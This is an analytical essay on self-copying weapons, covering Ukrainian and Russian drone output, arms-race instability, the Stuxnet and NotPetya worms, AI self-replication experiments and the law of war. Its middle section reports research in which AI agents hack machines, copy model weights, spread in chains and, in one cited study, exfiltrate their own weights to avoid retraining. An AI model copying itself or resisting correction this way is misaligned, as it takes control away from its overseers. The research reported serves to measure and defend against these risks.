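Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, put 2026 output at 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone, the small craft that a pilot steers by video (UA.News, *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year*, 2026). Both men have reason to sound confident, so their figures may be too high. If Ukraine made about 2 million drones in 2024 and makes 10 million a year now, its output has doubled about every ten months.

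Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) reports that the ministry's drone deliveries also rose, to almost 3.7 times those of a year earlier, and its contracts to 5.5 times. These figures count what the army ordered and received, with the help of more foreign money, so they don't show that factories expanded by the same amount.

Much of this growth came from adding more workbenches. OPB's *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a basement flat in Kyiv where a few people with pliers and tweezers made about 100 attack drones a month. At that rate, 10 million drones a year would take more than 8,000 such basements, so larger workshops must make most of them. Military units also do some of the assembly. *About $150 for airframe, about $875 for finished glider* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that the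 manufacturer BlueBird Tech sells its drone at every stage of completion, and that a unit buying the kit adds the control system, camera and electronics that it chooses.

More than 60 Ukrainian units use drones made by Frontline Robotics, which deliberately limits automation in its production. According to UNIAN's *Украинская компания Frontline Robotics меняет представления НАТО о производстве оружия*, which relays a Business Insider report, the company makes up to 20 small design changes a month and a major one every six months. Changing the design on an automated line would mean stopping the plant, and large machines are hard to replace after a missile strike. In the same account, Ukrainian soldiers say that a weapon can become useless within four to eight weeks as the enemy adapts.

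The same company is taking the opposite approach in Germany. Scroll.media's *Our Drones Are Modern And Adaptive* reports that the company and the German firm Quantum Systems announced Europe's first fully automated drone line for the Ukrainian forces in December 2025. LB.ua's *Українська Frontline Robotics представила НРК Фродо* (2026) reports that Ukraine received the first German-made batch in April 2026. Large machines are safer in Germany because it is far from the missiles. If the designs still change every few weeks, we will learn from the German line whether automation can keep up.

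Ukraine depends most on other countries for parts. According to a dozen manufacturers in AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still come largely from China. China's direct share of imported drone parts fell from nearly 90% in early 2024 to 28% in the first eight months of 2026, but many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were probably Chinese. One executive estimated that switching entirely to Western suppliers could raise costs by as much as 60% and cut production by a similar amount.

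Thermal cameras, which let a drone find people at night, are a clear example of how imported parts limit production. Europe makes about 600,000 of the sensors a year, and an executive at the Ukrainian camera maker Odd Systems puts Ukraine's need at 4 million. If China stopped selling them and nobody else stepped in, Ukraine could equip at most 15% of the drones that need them, no matter how many workshops it opened. The executive said of the few components still missing, "Without this 5%, there is no camera." The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research organisation, describes production lines that stalled because they lacked components costing pennies.

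Russia relies on China even more, partly because sanctions close other markets to it. In August 2026 the Egyptian news site Elbalad summarised a report by a Ukrainian think tank, the Centre for Defence Reforms. The think tank estimated that Russia makes 50,000 drones a month of one fibre-optic model, the KVN, and that these use 6 to 12 million kilometres of fibre a year. After Ukraine struck Russia's largest fibre plant in May 2025, imports of Chinese fibre rose from 191,000 to 527,000 kilometres within three months. These are an adversary's estimates, relayed through an Italian newspaper, but customs records support the dependence on Chinese fibre. Russian drone plants also rely on manual labour. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that the Alabuga factory, which builds long-range attack drones, had recruited young women from Africa to assemble them.

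China makes most of the world's civilian drones and installs more than half of the new industrial robots put into use worldwide each year, so it is closer than any other country to an industrial base that can replicate itself. In CNA's *China’s grip on drone components complicates Europe’s defence self-reliance*, the analyst Hao Nan attributes China's advantage to a network of manufacturers built up over decades rather than to any one component. The European Union acknowledged this in April 2026, when it let Ukraine spend EU loan money on drones even if parts from outside the approved countries made up more than 35% of their value.

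American numbers are much smaller. The Pentagon's $1.1 billion Drone Dominance programme was receiving 30,000 drones in June 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More* (2026). Harper's *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (2026) reports a plan to buy about 60,000 more from the winners of a September competition. Ukraine makes 60,000 drones in a little over two days at the rate Zelensky gave. The programme also bought 1,320 attack drones from a Ukrainian company. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports more than $6 billion of spending on unmanned systems in a year, but most of the 25,000 systems delivered defend against drones, and only about 1,300 are attack drones.

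### Starting first and striking first

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Mark Gubrud (1997) considered how military industries that can double their capacity cheaply might affect relations between rival states. He was thinking mainly of molecular machines that copy themselves in about 15 minutes, but he applied the argument to any military industry fully automated by AI. Without full automation, he noted, the supply of people limits how fast a country can arm. A fully automated industry can in principle copy itself, and its owner can order a build-up "without delay or resistance".

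He imagines two rivals with equal technology and resources, one of which begins doubling its arsenal. Each doubling that the other misses halves the size of its arsenal relative to the first's, so neither can safely wait to see what its rival intends. Strategists use the term arms-race instability for situations like this, where starting earlier brings a lasting advantage. He argues that the build-up would slow only when both sides began to run short of materials and energy, and that even then each would probably keep rearranging and improving its forces.

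By then each side has huge forces close to the other's, especially in the oceans, in space near the Earth and along borders. If one side attacks everywhere at once, it destroys many weapons before the warning can spread, so each side has a reason to strike first if it expects an attack. Strategists call this crisis instability. Even if neither side wants a war, a weaker state might build up in secret and then use its advantage before losing it, while a strong state might attack a fast-growing rival before being overtaken.

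How strong the pressure is depends on the doubling time. A state that starts h later than an equal rival faces odds of

2^(h/T) to 1

With a doubling time of 15 minutes, a side that starts an hour late is outnumbered 16 to 1, and no government could debate its response in time. With a doubling time of one year, a side that starts a month late is outnumbered only 1.06 to 1. The ratio is 1.41 to 1 after a delay of six months and 4 to 1 after two years, the figure Binder uses for a two-year head start. Even 1.41 to 1 could be decisive in the simplest model of a battle with aimed fire, which the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised during the First World War. In that model, strength grows with the square of numbers, so the larger side could destroy the other entirely and keep about 70% of its own force. Real battles rarely go this way, and losses depend on many other things.

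The pressure to strike early that Gubrud describes can arise without robots. Japanese naval planners knew in 1941 that the American warships already under construction would leave them hopelessly outnumbered within a few years, which was one reason Japan attacked when it did. The United States, however, did not attack the Soviet Union while it had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, even though it could see that the monopoly would not last. Automation would make this pressure arise more often, and possibly between more countries.

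Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill have discussed an even larger imbalance, in which one country outgrows the rest of the world. Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?* covers this scenario and the idea that having twice a rival's output could be worth a 30-year technological lead. If other countries' output stayed flat, a country with a quarter of world production would have to triple its output to match everyone else combined. This would take 19 months if its output doubled every year, or a little over five years if its output grew only as fast as electricity does in Binder's transition.

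### What would slow the race

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to doubt that an outnumbered state would be defenceless. A government that can destroy an attacker's cities doesn't need to match its drones. Gubrud accepted this for the early stages, but he thought that mass-produced shelters, interceptors and sabotage devices could weaken a small nuclear arsenal, and that states falling behind would respond by building more warheads, perhaps hundreds of thousands. If factories doubled yearly, those states would have several years to do this. Nuclear deterrence offers little to a country, such as Ukraine, that has no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

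If automated factories multiply slowly, states have less reason to rush to build them first, but nearly as much reason to attack first, because a state that sees itself falling behind over two or three years has plenty of time to decide on war. Gubrud's fear of a build-up completed within a day applies to molecular machines that nobody can make. For weapons made of steel and motors, the closest comparison is the naval and nuclear competition of the twentieth century, which was dangerous but gave governments time to negotiate.

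A large build-up is also hard to hide from satellites. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space (ten square kilometres), or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. But a plant that makes delivery drones looks much like one that makes attack drones, and a machine-tool plant can supply either civilian or military production. A rival would therefore know how fast the industrial base was growing, but not whether its owners meant to arm.

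The supply of parts may restrain the arms race more than anything else for the next few years. Ukraine and Russia already buy from the same Chinese factories. The Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy once tried to order antennas it had found on a captured Russian drone. The supplier had developed them for Russia, so it first refused and then agreed on condition of secrecy. An exporter that supplies both rivals can decide whose arsenal grows faster, so governments that depend on one will want their own supply. Vyriy has already made this shift. About 90% of its components came from China three years ago, and 70% to 80% are now Ukrainian. If many states do the same, this restraint will weaken just as automated factories become possible. It would limit China least, because China largely supplies itself.

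### Copying at the front or in the rear

Factories in the rear would give an army all the growth it could use. Robots that copied themselves at the front would have one advantage over those factories, which is that they would need no supply line. They could replace their losses behind enemy lines, on the sea floor or on a distant island, and the enemy would have no single plant to bomb. Ukraine's strike on the Russian fibre plant shows that rear factories are vulnerable, but scattering production across workshops reduces that risk without self-copying robots.

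Building robots in the field would be far less efficient than delivering them. A truck with a ten-tonne load can deliver 1,000 robots of 10 kilograms each in a day. Building the same robots from soil in a month would require several football pitches of solar panels, in full view of enemy aircraft. A robot that carried its own furnace and machine tools would also have little capacity left for weapons or armour. Robots could instead build copies from finished parts, but an army would have to deliver those parts and could just as well deliver complete robots.

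A robot that took two months to reproduce might also be copying a design that the enemy had already learned to defeat. Workshops behind the front can change the next batch within days, based on what soldiers tell them. A self-copying fleet could receive new designs by radio, but jamming would make that difficult, and the enemy might send designs of its own.

Capturing a weapon would give an enemy more if the weapon could copy itself. An enemy that recovers a crashed drone today gets one drone and perhaps its software, but a working self-copying weapon would carry the full instructions and the means to make more, which the enemy could turn against the original makers.

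Control is another concern. Gubrud thought a related weapon, a germ that copies itself freely and kills people with particular genes, was possible but dangerous to its creators. It would also be useless against an enemy whose war machine doesn't depend on people. Commanders have similar reasons to distrust robots they can't count, especially if some keep operating after the war ends.

Armies already do a limited form of field production when units finish BlueBird's drone kits themselves. Soldiers choose the electronics to suit the jamming in their sector, while the airframes, motors and chips arrive from elsewhere. Robots could take over this tedious assembly, but the supply of parts would still limit how many drones they could build.

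## Can weapons made of software already copy themselves?

Computer worms are the only man-made self-copying weapons that states have used. (The Japanese army spread plague in China during the Second World War, but it took the bacteria from nature.) The worms Stuxnet, in 2010, and NotPetya, in 2017, both spread far beyond their targets. Since 2025 researchers have also tested whether AI models can install working copies of themselves on other computers, and several models have done so in laboratory networks with weak defences.

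### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built the worm, though neither government has acknowledged this. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm spread on USB sticks and across local networks of Windows computers. On each computer it searched for the Siemens software that programs industrial controllers. It then checked whether a controller was running at least 33 motor drives, from either of two manufacturers, at the speeds that centrifuges need. It altered the centrifuges' speed only if everything matched, spinning them too fast and then slowing them almost to a stop, while hiding the change from the operators.

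Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, concluded that Stuxnet may have destroyed them. The setback was short, and the plant's output of enriched uranium rose during 2010.

A Belarusian security firm found the Stuxnet worm in June 2010. By the end of September, the security company Symantec estimated that it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 other countries. The oil company Chevron later said it had found Stuxnet on its own network. The worm did almost no harm outside Natanz, because nobody else's equipment matched the configuration it was written to attack.

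Sanger's sources said a programming error let the Stuxnet worm escape from the plant on an engineer's laptop. Symantec's evidence suggests that the worm was spreading through ordinary offices before it reached the centrifuges. Each copy logged the computers it had passed through, and the logs led back to five organisations in Iran.

Stuxnet's developers built in several limits on its spread. The worm erased itself from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers, and every copy was to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. An earlier version spread only through the project files that Siemens engineers exchange. The developers later added faster ways to spread, presumably because the earlier version was not reaching enough machines, and the three-computer limit did not apply to copies that moved over a network.

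### NotPetya

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017 in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. It demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the program kept no key that could restore the files. The United States, Britain and other governments blamed the Russian military, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers. Russia denies responsibility.

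A Ukrainian minister estimated that the worm wiped a tenth of the country's computers. It also reached foreign companies with offices there and spread worldwide through their internal networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, at a cost of up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck later claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The worm even hit the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The worm destroyed only data, and governments disagree on whether that counts as an attack under the law of war.

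The attackers released NotPetya through tampered updates to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, which kept most infections in Ukraine. The worm searched for new targets on the networks it had entered, not the whole internet. The attackers did little else to limit its spread, though they could have been more selective. The security company ESET found that the tampered updates also collected each company's Ukrainian registration number, which the attackers could have used to tell victims apart, but NotPetya did not check it.

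Within a day, researchers found a way to stop the worm. It looked for a file with a particular name and quit if the file was there, most likely to avoid running twice on one machine. Anyone could protect a computer by creating that file, but only if the worm had not yet reached that computer.

### Why nobody could call them back

Computers copy files exactly, so limits written into a self-replicating program carry over to each copy. The hundred-thousandth copy of Stuxnet had the same target list and end date as the first.

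The limits that each copy inherits work only as well as the programmers' foresight allows. Stuxnet's target list worked, so it broke machines in only one building despite infecting computers in 150 countries. But its limits on spreading were much too loose, and its end date came two years after its discovery, long after antivirus companies had learned to remove it. NotPetya had no end date, and its programmers had no way to stop copies already running inside Maersk.

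Outsiders sometimes stop a worm by luck. WannaCry, which the United States and Britain attribute to North Korea, infected more than 200,000 computers in May 2017. Before doing any damage, it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, a check that a more careful author would have left out. When the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered the address for about $11, new infections became harmless.

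Everyone a worm infects also receives a copy of its design. Security companies analyzed Stuxnet and published how it worked. WannaCry and NotPetya both used an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had built and an anonymous group had put online in April 2017. Two governments hostile to the United States were using the tool within three months.

### How an AI model could copy itself

AI self-replication is when an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software) sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The copy must include both the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its responses) and the software that runs the model.

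A language model cannot normally read its own weights, but *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent with access to a file system can copy the file that holds them and start a new instance. This is von Neumann's scheme, except that the hardware already exists. The agent is the controller, the weights are the tape, and the computer's ordinary copying function duplicates the tape without interpreting it. The copy is perfect, so the lineage would not evolve.

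The weights are much larger than a worm. Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte, while the largest model that the researchers below copied takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 200,000 times as much. The model also needs a powerful graphics processor to run, which most computers do not have.

### Tests on machines the AI could already use

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a benchmark that splits self-replication into 20 groups of tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of model weights, installing them on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of passing within ten attempts on each of 15 groups.

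AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) tracks progress on 11 of the 20. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worst at installing the copy and keeping access to the machine.

RepliBench scores each task separately, which overstates the models' ability to copy themselves, since a real copy needs every step to work. If a model had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The tasks are also simplified, and a real agent would have to stay undetected throughout.

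Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves without being asked. Each agent ran a service on a cluster, a group of servers under shared management software, and had to keep response times acceptable as requests increased. Researchers ran ten trials with each of 21 model versions and counted a trial as a replication if at least one new copy started. Ten versions replicated in every trial, and three never did. The larger versions of Alibaba's Qwen models tended to make more copies than the job needed. Qwen-2.5-72B did so in all ten trials, making 66 copies in total, while Anthropic's models never did.

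Those rates are less alarming than they look, because starting extra copies is the standard remedy for an overloaded service. The agents also had permission to manage the cluster and a manual explaining how. Agents that used models hosted on companies' own servers did not copy any weights, because the new copies called the same hosted model.

In a more informative follow-up, the researchers told agents not to use or interfere with the cluster's resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then replicated in 20% of trials, down from 90%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, but one version of Qwen3-32B still replicated in 90%. When the researchers also told agents that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed, o4-mini's rate rose to 30%, a difference of one trial out of ten.

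In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the February update of the same report, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) made the test harder. An automated process kept shutting down the agent's service, and the agent succeeded only if it set up a separate service that the process did not touch. Eighteen of the 21 versions noticed the threat and decided to act in every trial, but 14 never completed the last step. Many kept adding copies to the service that was being shut down. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70% of trials.

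The instructions made the agent responsible for keeping the service available, so setting up a replacement was its job, although Liu and colleagues describe this as behaviour under a threat to survival. The test measured skill, mostly in models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and provides little evidence about whether a model has a drive to survive.

### Tests where the AI had to break in

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, combined the steps in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). An agent received one prompt telling it to break into a second machine and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The percentages in the second and third columns exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

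| Model | Took full control of the machine | Left a working copy | Left a working copy, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 100% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 64% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 81% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% | 27% |

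Breaking into a machine was easier than copying a model onto it. Claude Opus 4 took control every time but usually failed to transfer the weights. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often when handing the copying to a second agent. The Claude models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of themselves because they could not access their own weights, which are on Anthropic's servers. Only the Qwen results are therefore self-replication in the strict sense.

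The copies could copy themselves in turn. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. This was a demonstration on prepared machines and did not measure how often such a chain would succeed. In repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, but each machine had a different weakness, and the later ones may have been harder to exploit.

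A worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average. If a copy can reach k suitable machines and succeeds on each with probability p, it needs

k × p > 1

At a 33% success rate, a copy must reach at least four machines. At 6%, it must reach 17, each with a big enough graphics processor and a weakness that the model can exploit. Such machines are rare on the open internet, and Air and colleagues think finding them would be the main obstacle. In their test, they gave the agent the target's address, used one simple flaw per machine and left out the defences a company would have.

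The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly made a related criticism in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, saying that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim would be very noticeable. Air and colleagues had already argued that AI companies move files of that size all the time, and that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need days to notice an intruder. Both points can be right, since a transfer that stands out at a hospital might not at a data centre, which is also where the graphics processors are.

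### Smaller models and borrowed computers

The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) gets around the shortage of suitable machines by running an openly available model on victims that have the hardware and letting copies on weaker machines use it. It works out a new attack for each machine it reaches, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of 15 trials, each a week long, on an isolated network of 33 machines. On average the worm gained high-level access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, and the longest chain of copies was seven generations. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended.

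The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the researchers did not try to hide the worm. Ordinary measures such as patching known flaws and dividing a network into isolated sections would still block it. But no AI company could switch it off, because it doesn't use any company's service.

AI models are also becoming small enough to run on cheap hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got itself or another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and larger models could do the whole sequence. However, Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic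 Warns* (2026) notes that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026.

They estimate that the number of copies of such a program would double every few days. If it doubled every three days, it would spread from one device to a million in 60 days, provided it did not run out of vulnerable devices. That is slow for a worm, but it could not be stopped from any central point.

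AI models are quickly getting better at breaking into computer networks. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models took over AISI's simulation of a hardened company network in every completed run. An older model had always failed there. The two models had their safeguards off, and nobody responded to the attack.

Keeping copies running is still difficult. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report from December 2026, explains that renting servers requires a means of payment and sometimes proof of identity. Engineers have so far dealt with agents that strayed outside their test environments by switching the models off. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thought unauthorised copying might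 be more likely inside an AI company, which already has the servers and software to run powerful models.

By December 2025, AISI had not seen any model try to copy itself spontaneously, but researchers have provoked attempts. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus, after training on documents that warned it would be retrained to obey harmful requests, copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. A military or criminal user would not need a model with this tendency, since a prompt is enough to make it try.

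### From computers to drones

A program that spreads through a fleet of drones gains control of weapons but adds none, so its growth levels off. If n drones out of N are already infected, and each infected drone takes over others at a rate r while most of the fleet is still clean, then

new infections per hour = r × n × (1 − n/N)

Suppose a worm infects one drone in a fleet of 1,000, and the number of infected drones at first doubles every hour. The worm controls half the fleet after about ten hours and nearly all of it after 17, when few drones are left to infect. If each drone carries one warhead, the worm can cause at most 1,000 strikes.

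The worm could still increase the number of autonomous weapons. Many drones that need a pilot already carry a camera and a small computer. If the worm installed software that searched for targets, a fleet of piloted drones would become a fleet of autonomous ones.

For that to happen, the drones would need to share a flaw, which is likely where an army buys thousands of one model. The worm would also need a way to spread between them and enough access to each drone to change how it flies or attacks. Drones that check where new software comes from before accepting it would be much harder to take over.

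AI models would be hard to copy between drones in flight. A 9-billion-weight model, compressed to half a byte per weight, takes up 4.5 gigabytes. That fits on the cheaper Jetson Orin modules that Russia puts in its drones, though the drone's own vision software also needs memory. Sending the model to another drone over a radio link of 10 megabits a second would take an hour, longer than most small attack drones can fly. Sending a conventional worm the size of Stuxnet would take less than half a second. An AI model would therefore be more useful on the ground, finding flaws, while a much smaller program spread between drones.

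Most attack drones also fly only once, so a worm on board is destroyed with the drone. To persist, the worm would have to infect equipment that stays behind, such as the computers that load missions and install updates. NotPetya entered Ukraine through a software update, and a worm on a drone maker's update server would reach a fleet the same way.

In 2011 the US Air Force found password-stealing malware on computers that supported its Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. *Wired* reported that the malware had probably arrived on portable drives used to load maps. The Air Force called it a nuisance and said it had not affected flights.

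The clearest evidence that a worm could pass from robot to robot comes from civilian machines. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. The flaw let an attacker take full control of a robot by short-range radio, so an infected robot could in principle find and take over others nearby without human help. Nobody has reported a worm that does this. In 2016 Eyal Ronen, Adi Shamir and colleagues showed something similar for smart light bulbs. They calculated that an infection could spread across a city the size of Paris if the city had about 15,000 of the bulbs, because each bulb would then have enough neighbours within radio range. A dense swarm of drones would meet that condition more easily than drones scattered along a front.

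Official assessments treat the danger as one form of hacking. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons lists enemy cyberattacks and supply-chain infiltration among the causes of failure that developers must guard against. In a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre argued that autonomous weapons make such failures worse because every copy shares the same weakness, so a whole fleet can fail at once, whereas soldiers in a group make different mistakes. No government appears to have published an estimate of how far a worm would spread through a real drone fleet.

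Cutting the radio link protects a drone in flight but makes it impossible to recall. The Russian drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for reaching an operator, so no worm could have entered them on the way, and the people who launched them could not have turned them back.

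## What does the law of war say about a weapon that copies itself?

No treaty mentions machines that copy themselves. The general rules of the law of war apply to every weapon, though, and would probably forbid an army to use an armed robot that multiplies without limit, but they would not stop a state from building one. The Biological Weapons Convention bans a class of self-copying weapons from the development stage on, but it covers living agents and toxins, not robots made of metal and chips.

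### Rules for every weapon

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on wars between states. More than 170 countries have joined it, but the United States, Israel and India have not. Many of its rules still bind them as customary law, which comes from what states consistently do and accept as binding.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at military targets, never at civilians or their property. Article 51 of the Protocol also bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attackers do not aim at a specific military target, or if they use a weapon that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. *Rule 12* of the Red Cross study of customary law treats the same definition as binding in civil wars too.

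Germ warfare is the usual example of a weapon whose effects nobody can limit. An army can aim a plague bomb at a barracks, but it can't keep the plague there. It is less clear whether a growing number of robots counts as an "effect" in this sense. The law limits harm to civilians, and ten thousand robots that reliably attacked only tanks might cause little. The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), a study of cyber warfare by an international group of lawyers, supports this reading. It concludes that malware like Stuxnet does not break the rule merely by spreading through civilian computers, provided it damages only the enemy equipment it was written for. By the same reasoning, a self-copying robot would break Article 51 because of what its copies may do to civilians, not because there are many of them.

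Under the rule of proportionality, an attack is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. A commander can't estimate that harm for a fleet whose final size is unknown. If each strike counted as a separate attack, the commander wouldn't need that estimate, but nobody would weigh harm against advantage, because no person decides on those strikes. Treating the release of the first robot as the attack would put a person in charge of the decision, but the advantage would be hard to call concrete, because it would include what robots not yet built might do months later to targets nobody has yet identified.

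Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. Nobody could call back a copy of a self-replicating weapon, and it might attack a year after the last human check. Artillery shells can't be called back either and are lawful, but they land within a minute or two of the decision to fire.

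Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is developing or buying a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) explains how to conduct this review. Chengeta (2016) argues in *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems the Subject of Article 36* that the duty is also customary law, and so binds states that have not joined the Protocol. The United States reviews its weapons, but few other countries are known to, which weakens this argument. Each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result.

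Reviewers test a prototype, but an army with a self-copying weapon would fight mostly with copies. Cameras and aiming gear can't be copied exactly, as software can. Suppose each act of copying has a 1% chance of spoiling the aim, and later copies inherit the fault. A tenth-generation robot would then have a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of still aiming as the prototype did, and about a 10% chance of being a weapon that nobody had reviewed.

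The Protocol also forbids methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. The damage must be all three, so the rule would not cover robots that stripped a few fields for fuel, but it would clearly cover the runaway copiers that Freitas imagined, which eat the biosphere.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It now has 189 members, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office. Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in kinds or amounts that peaceful purposes cannot justify. The same ban covers equipment designed to deliver them in war. The Convention has no list of banned germs, so a laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a tonne would be hard to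 justify.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons partly because germs can copy themselves. When President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, he cited their "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". But the Convention also covers toxins, which cannot reproduce, according to a United Nations text, and its preamble gives the moral reason that using such weapons would be repugnant to the conscience of mankind. Nixon also had little to lose by giving them up, since he had nuclear weapons and generals who doubted that germs were much use in battle. Armies might find a controllable self-copying robot more useful than germs, and states would then be slower to give it up.

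The Biological Weapons Convention's ban covers engineered organisms. Article I applies to biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", and in the *Final Document of the Seventh Review Conference* (2011) the member states agreed that this includes agents "artificially created or altered", along with their components. They repeated this in 2016 but not at the next review conference, in 2022. That conference dropped its article-by-article review because there was no consensus on it, according to CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023). *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) applies the 2011 reasoning to DNA that a machine prints from a computer file. It also cites the International Court of Justice, which held in 1996 that the law of war applies to all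 weapons, whatever technology they use.

Part-living machines are harder to classify. Coghlan and Leins (2021) argue in *Will self-replicating xenobots cure diseases, yield new bioweapons* that the Convention already bans any hostile use of xenobots, the clusters of frog cells that sweep loose cells into copies of themselves. That is probably right, though the Convention never defines a biological agent. A 1969 UN General Assembly resolution described biological agents of warfare as organisms that work by multiplying inside the person, animal or plant they attack, which a xenobot would not do. The Convention's phrase, "microbial or other biological agents", is broader. A xenobot carrying a toxin would also count as a means of delivery. A metal robot with a gun and living muscle in its legs would probably escape the ban, because the living part would not do the harm.

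The Biological Weapons Convention does not cover a robot with no living parts. Alexanian and colleagues argue that the treaty covers new ways of making biological agents, but their argument does not extend it to things that aren't biological. Freitas worried about a tiny machine that feeds on tyre rubber and spreads along the roads. The Convention would arguably ban this machine if it were built from bacteria but, oddly, would not if it were built from diamond.

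Even the bacterial version is open to dispute. Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025), in *Redefining Biological Weapons*, argue that the Convention's implicit focus on disease leaves a gap for microbes that attack materials, and they propose adding harm to "inanimate entities" to the definition. Natural bacteria can degrade steel pipes within one to nine months, and engineered strains might need only weeks. The gap is smaller than the paper suggests, because Article I doesn't limit the ban to agents that harm living things. But the 2011 declaration gives the paper's argument some support, because it mentions only agents that affect "humans, animals or plants".

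The Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The Soviet Union signed in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ-weapons programme into the largest ever. Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

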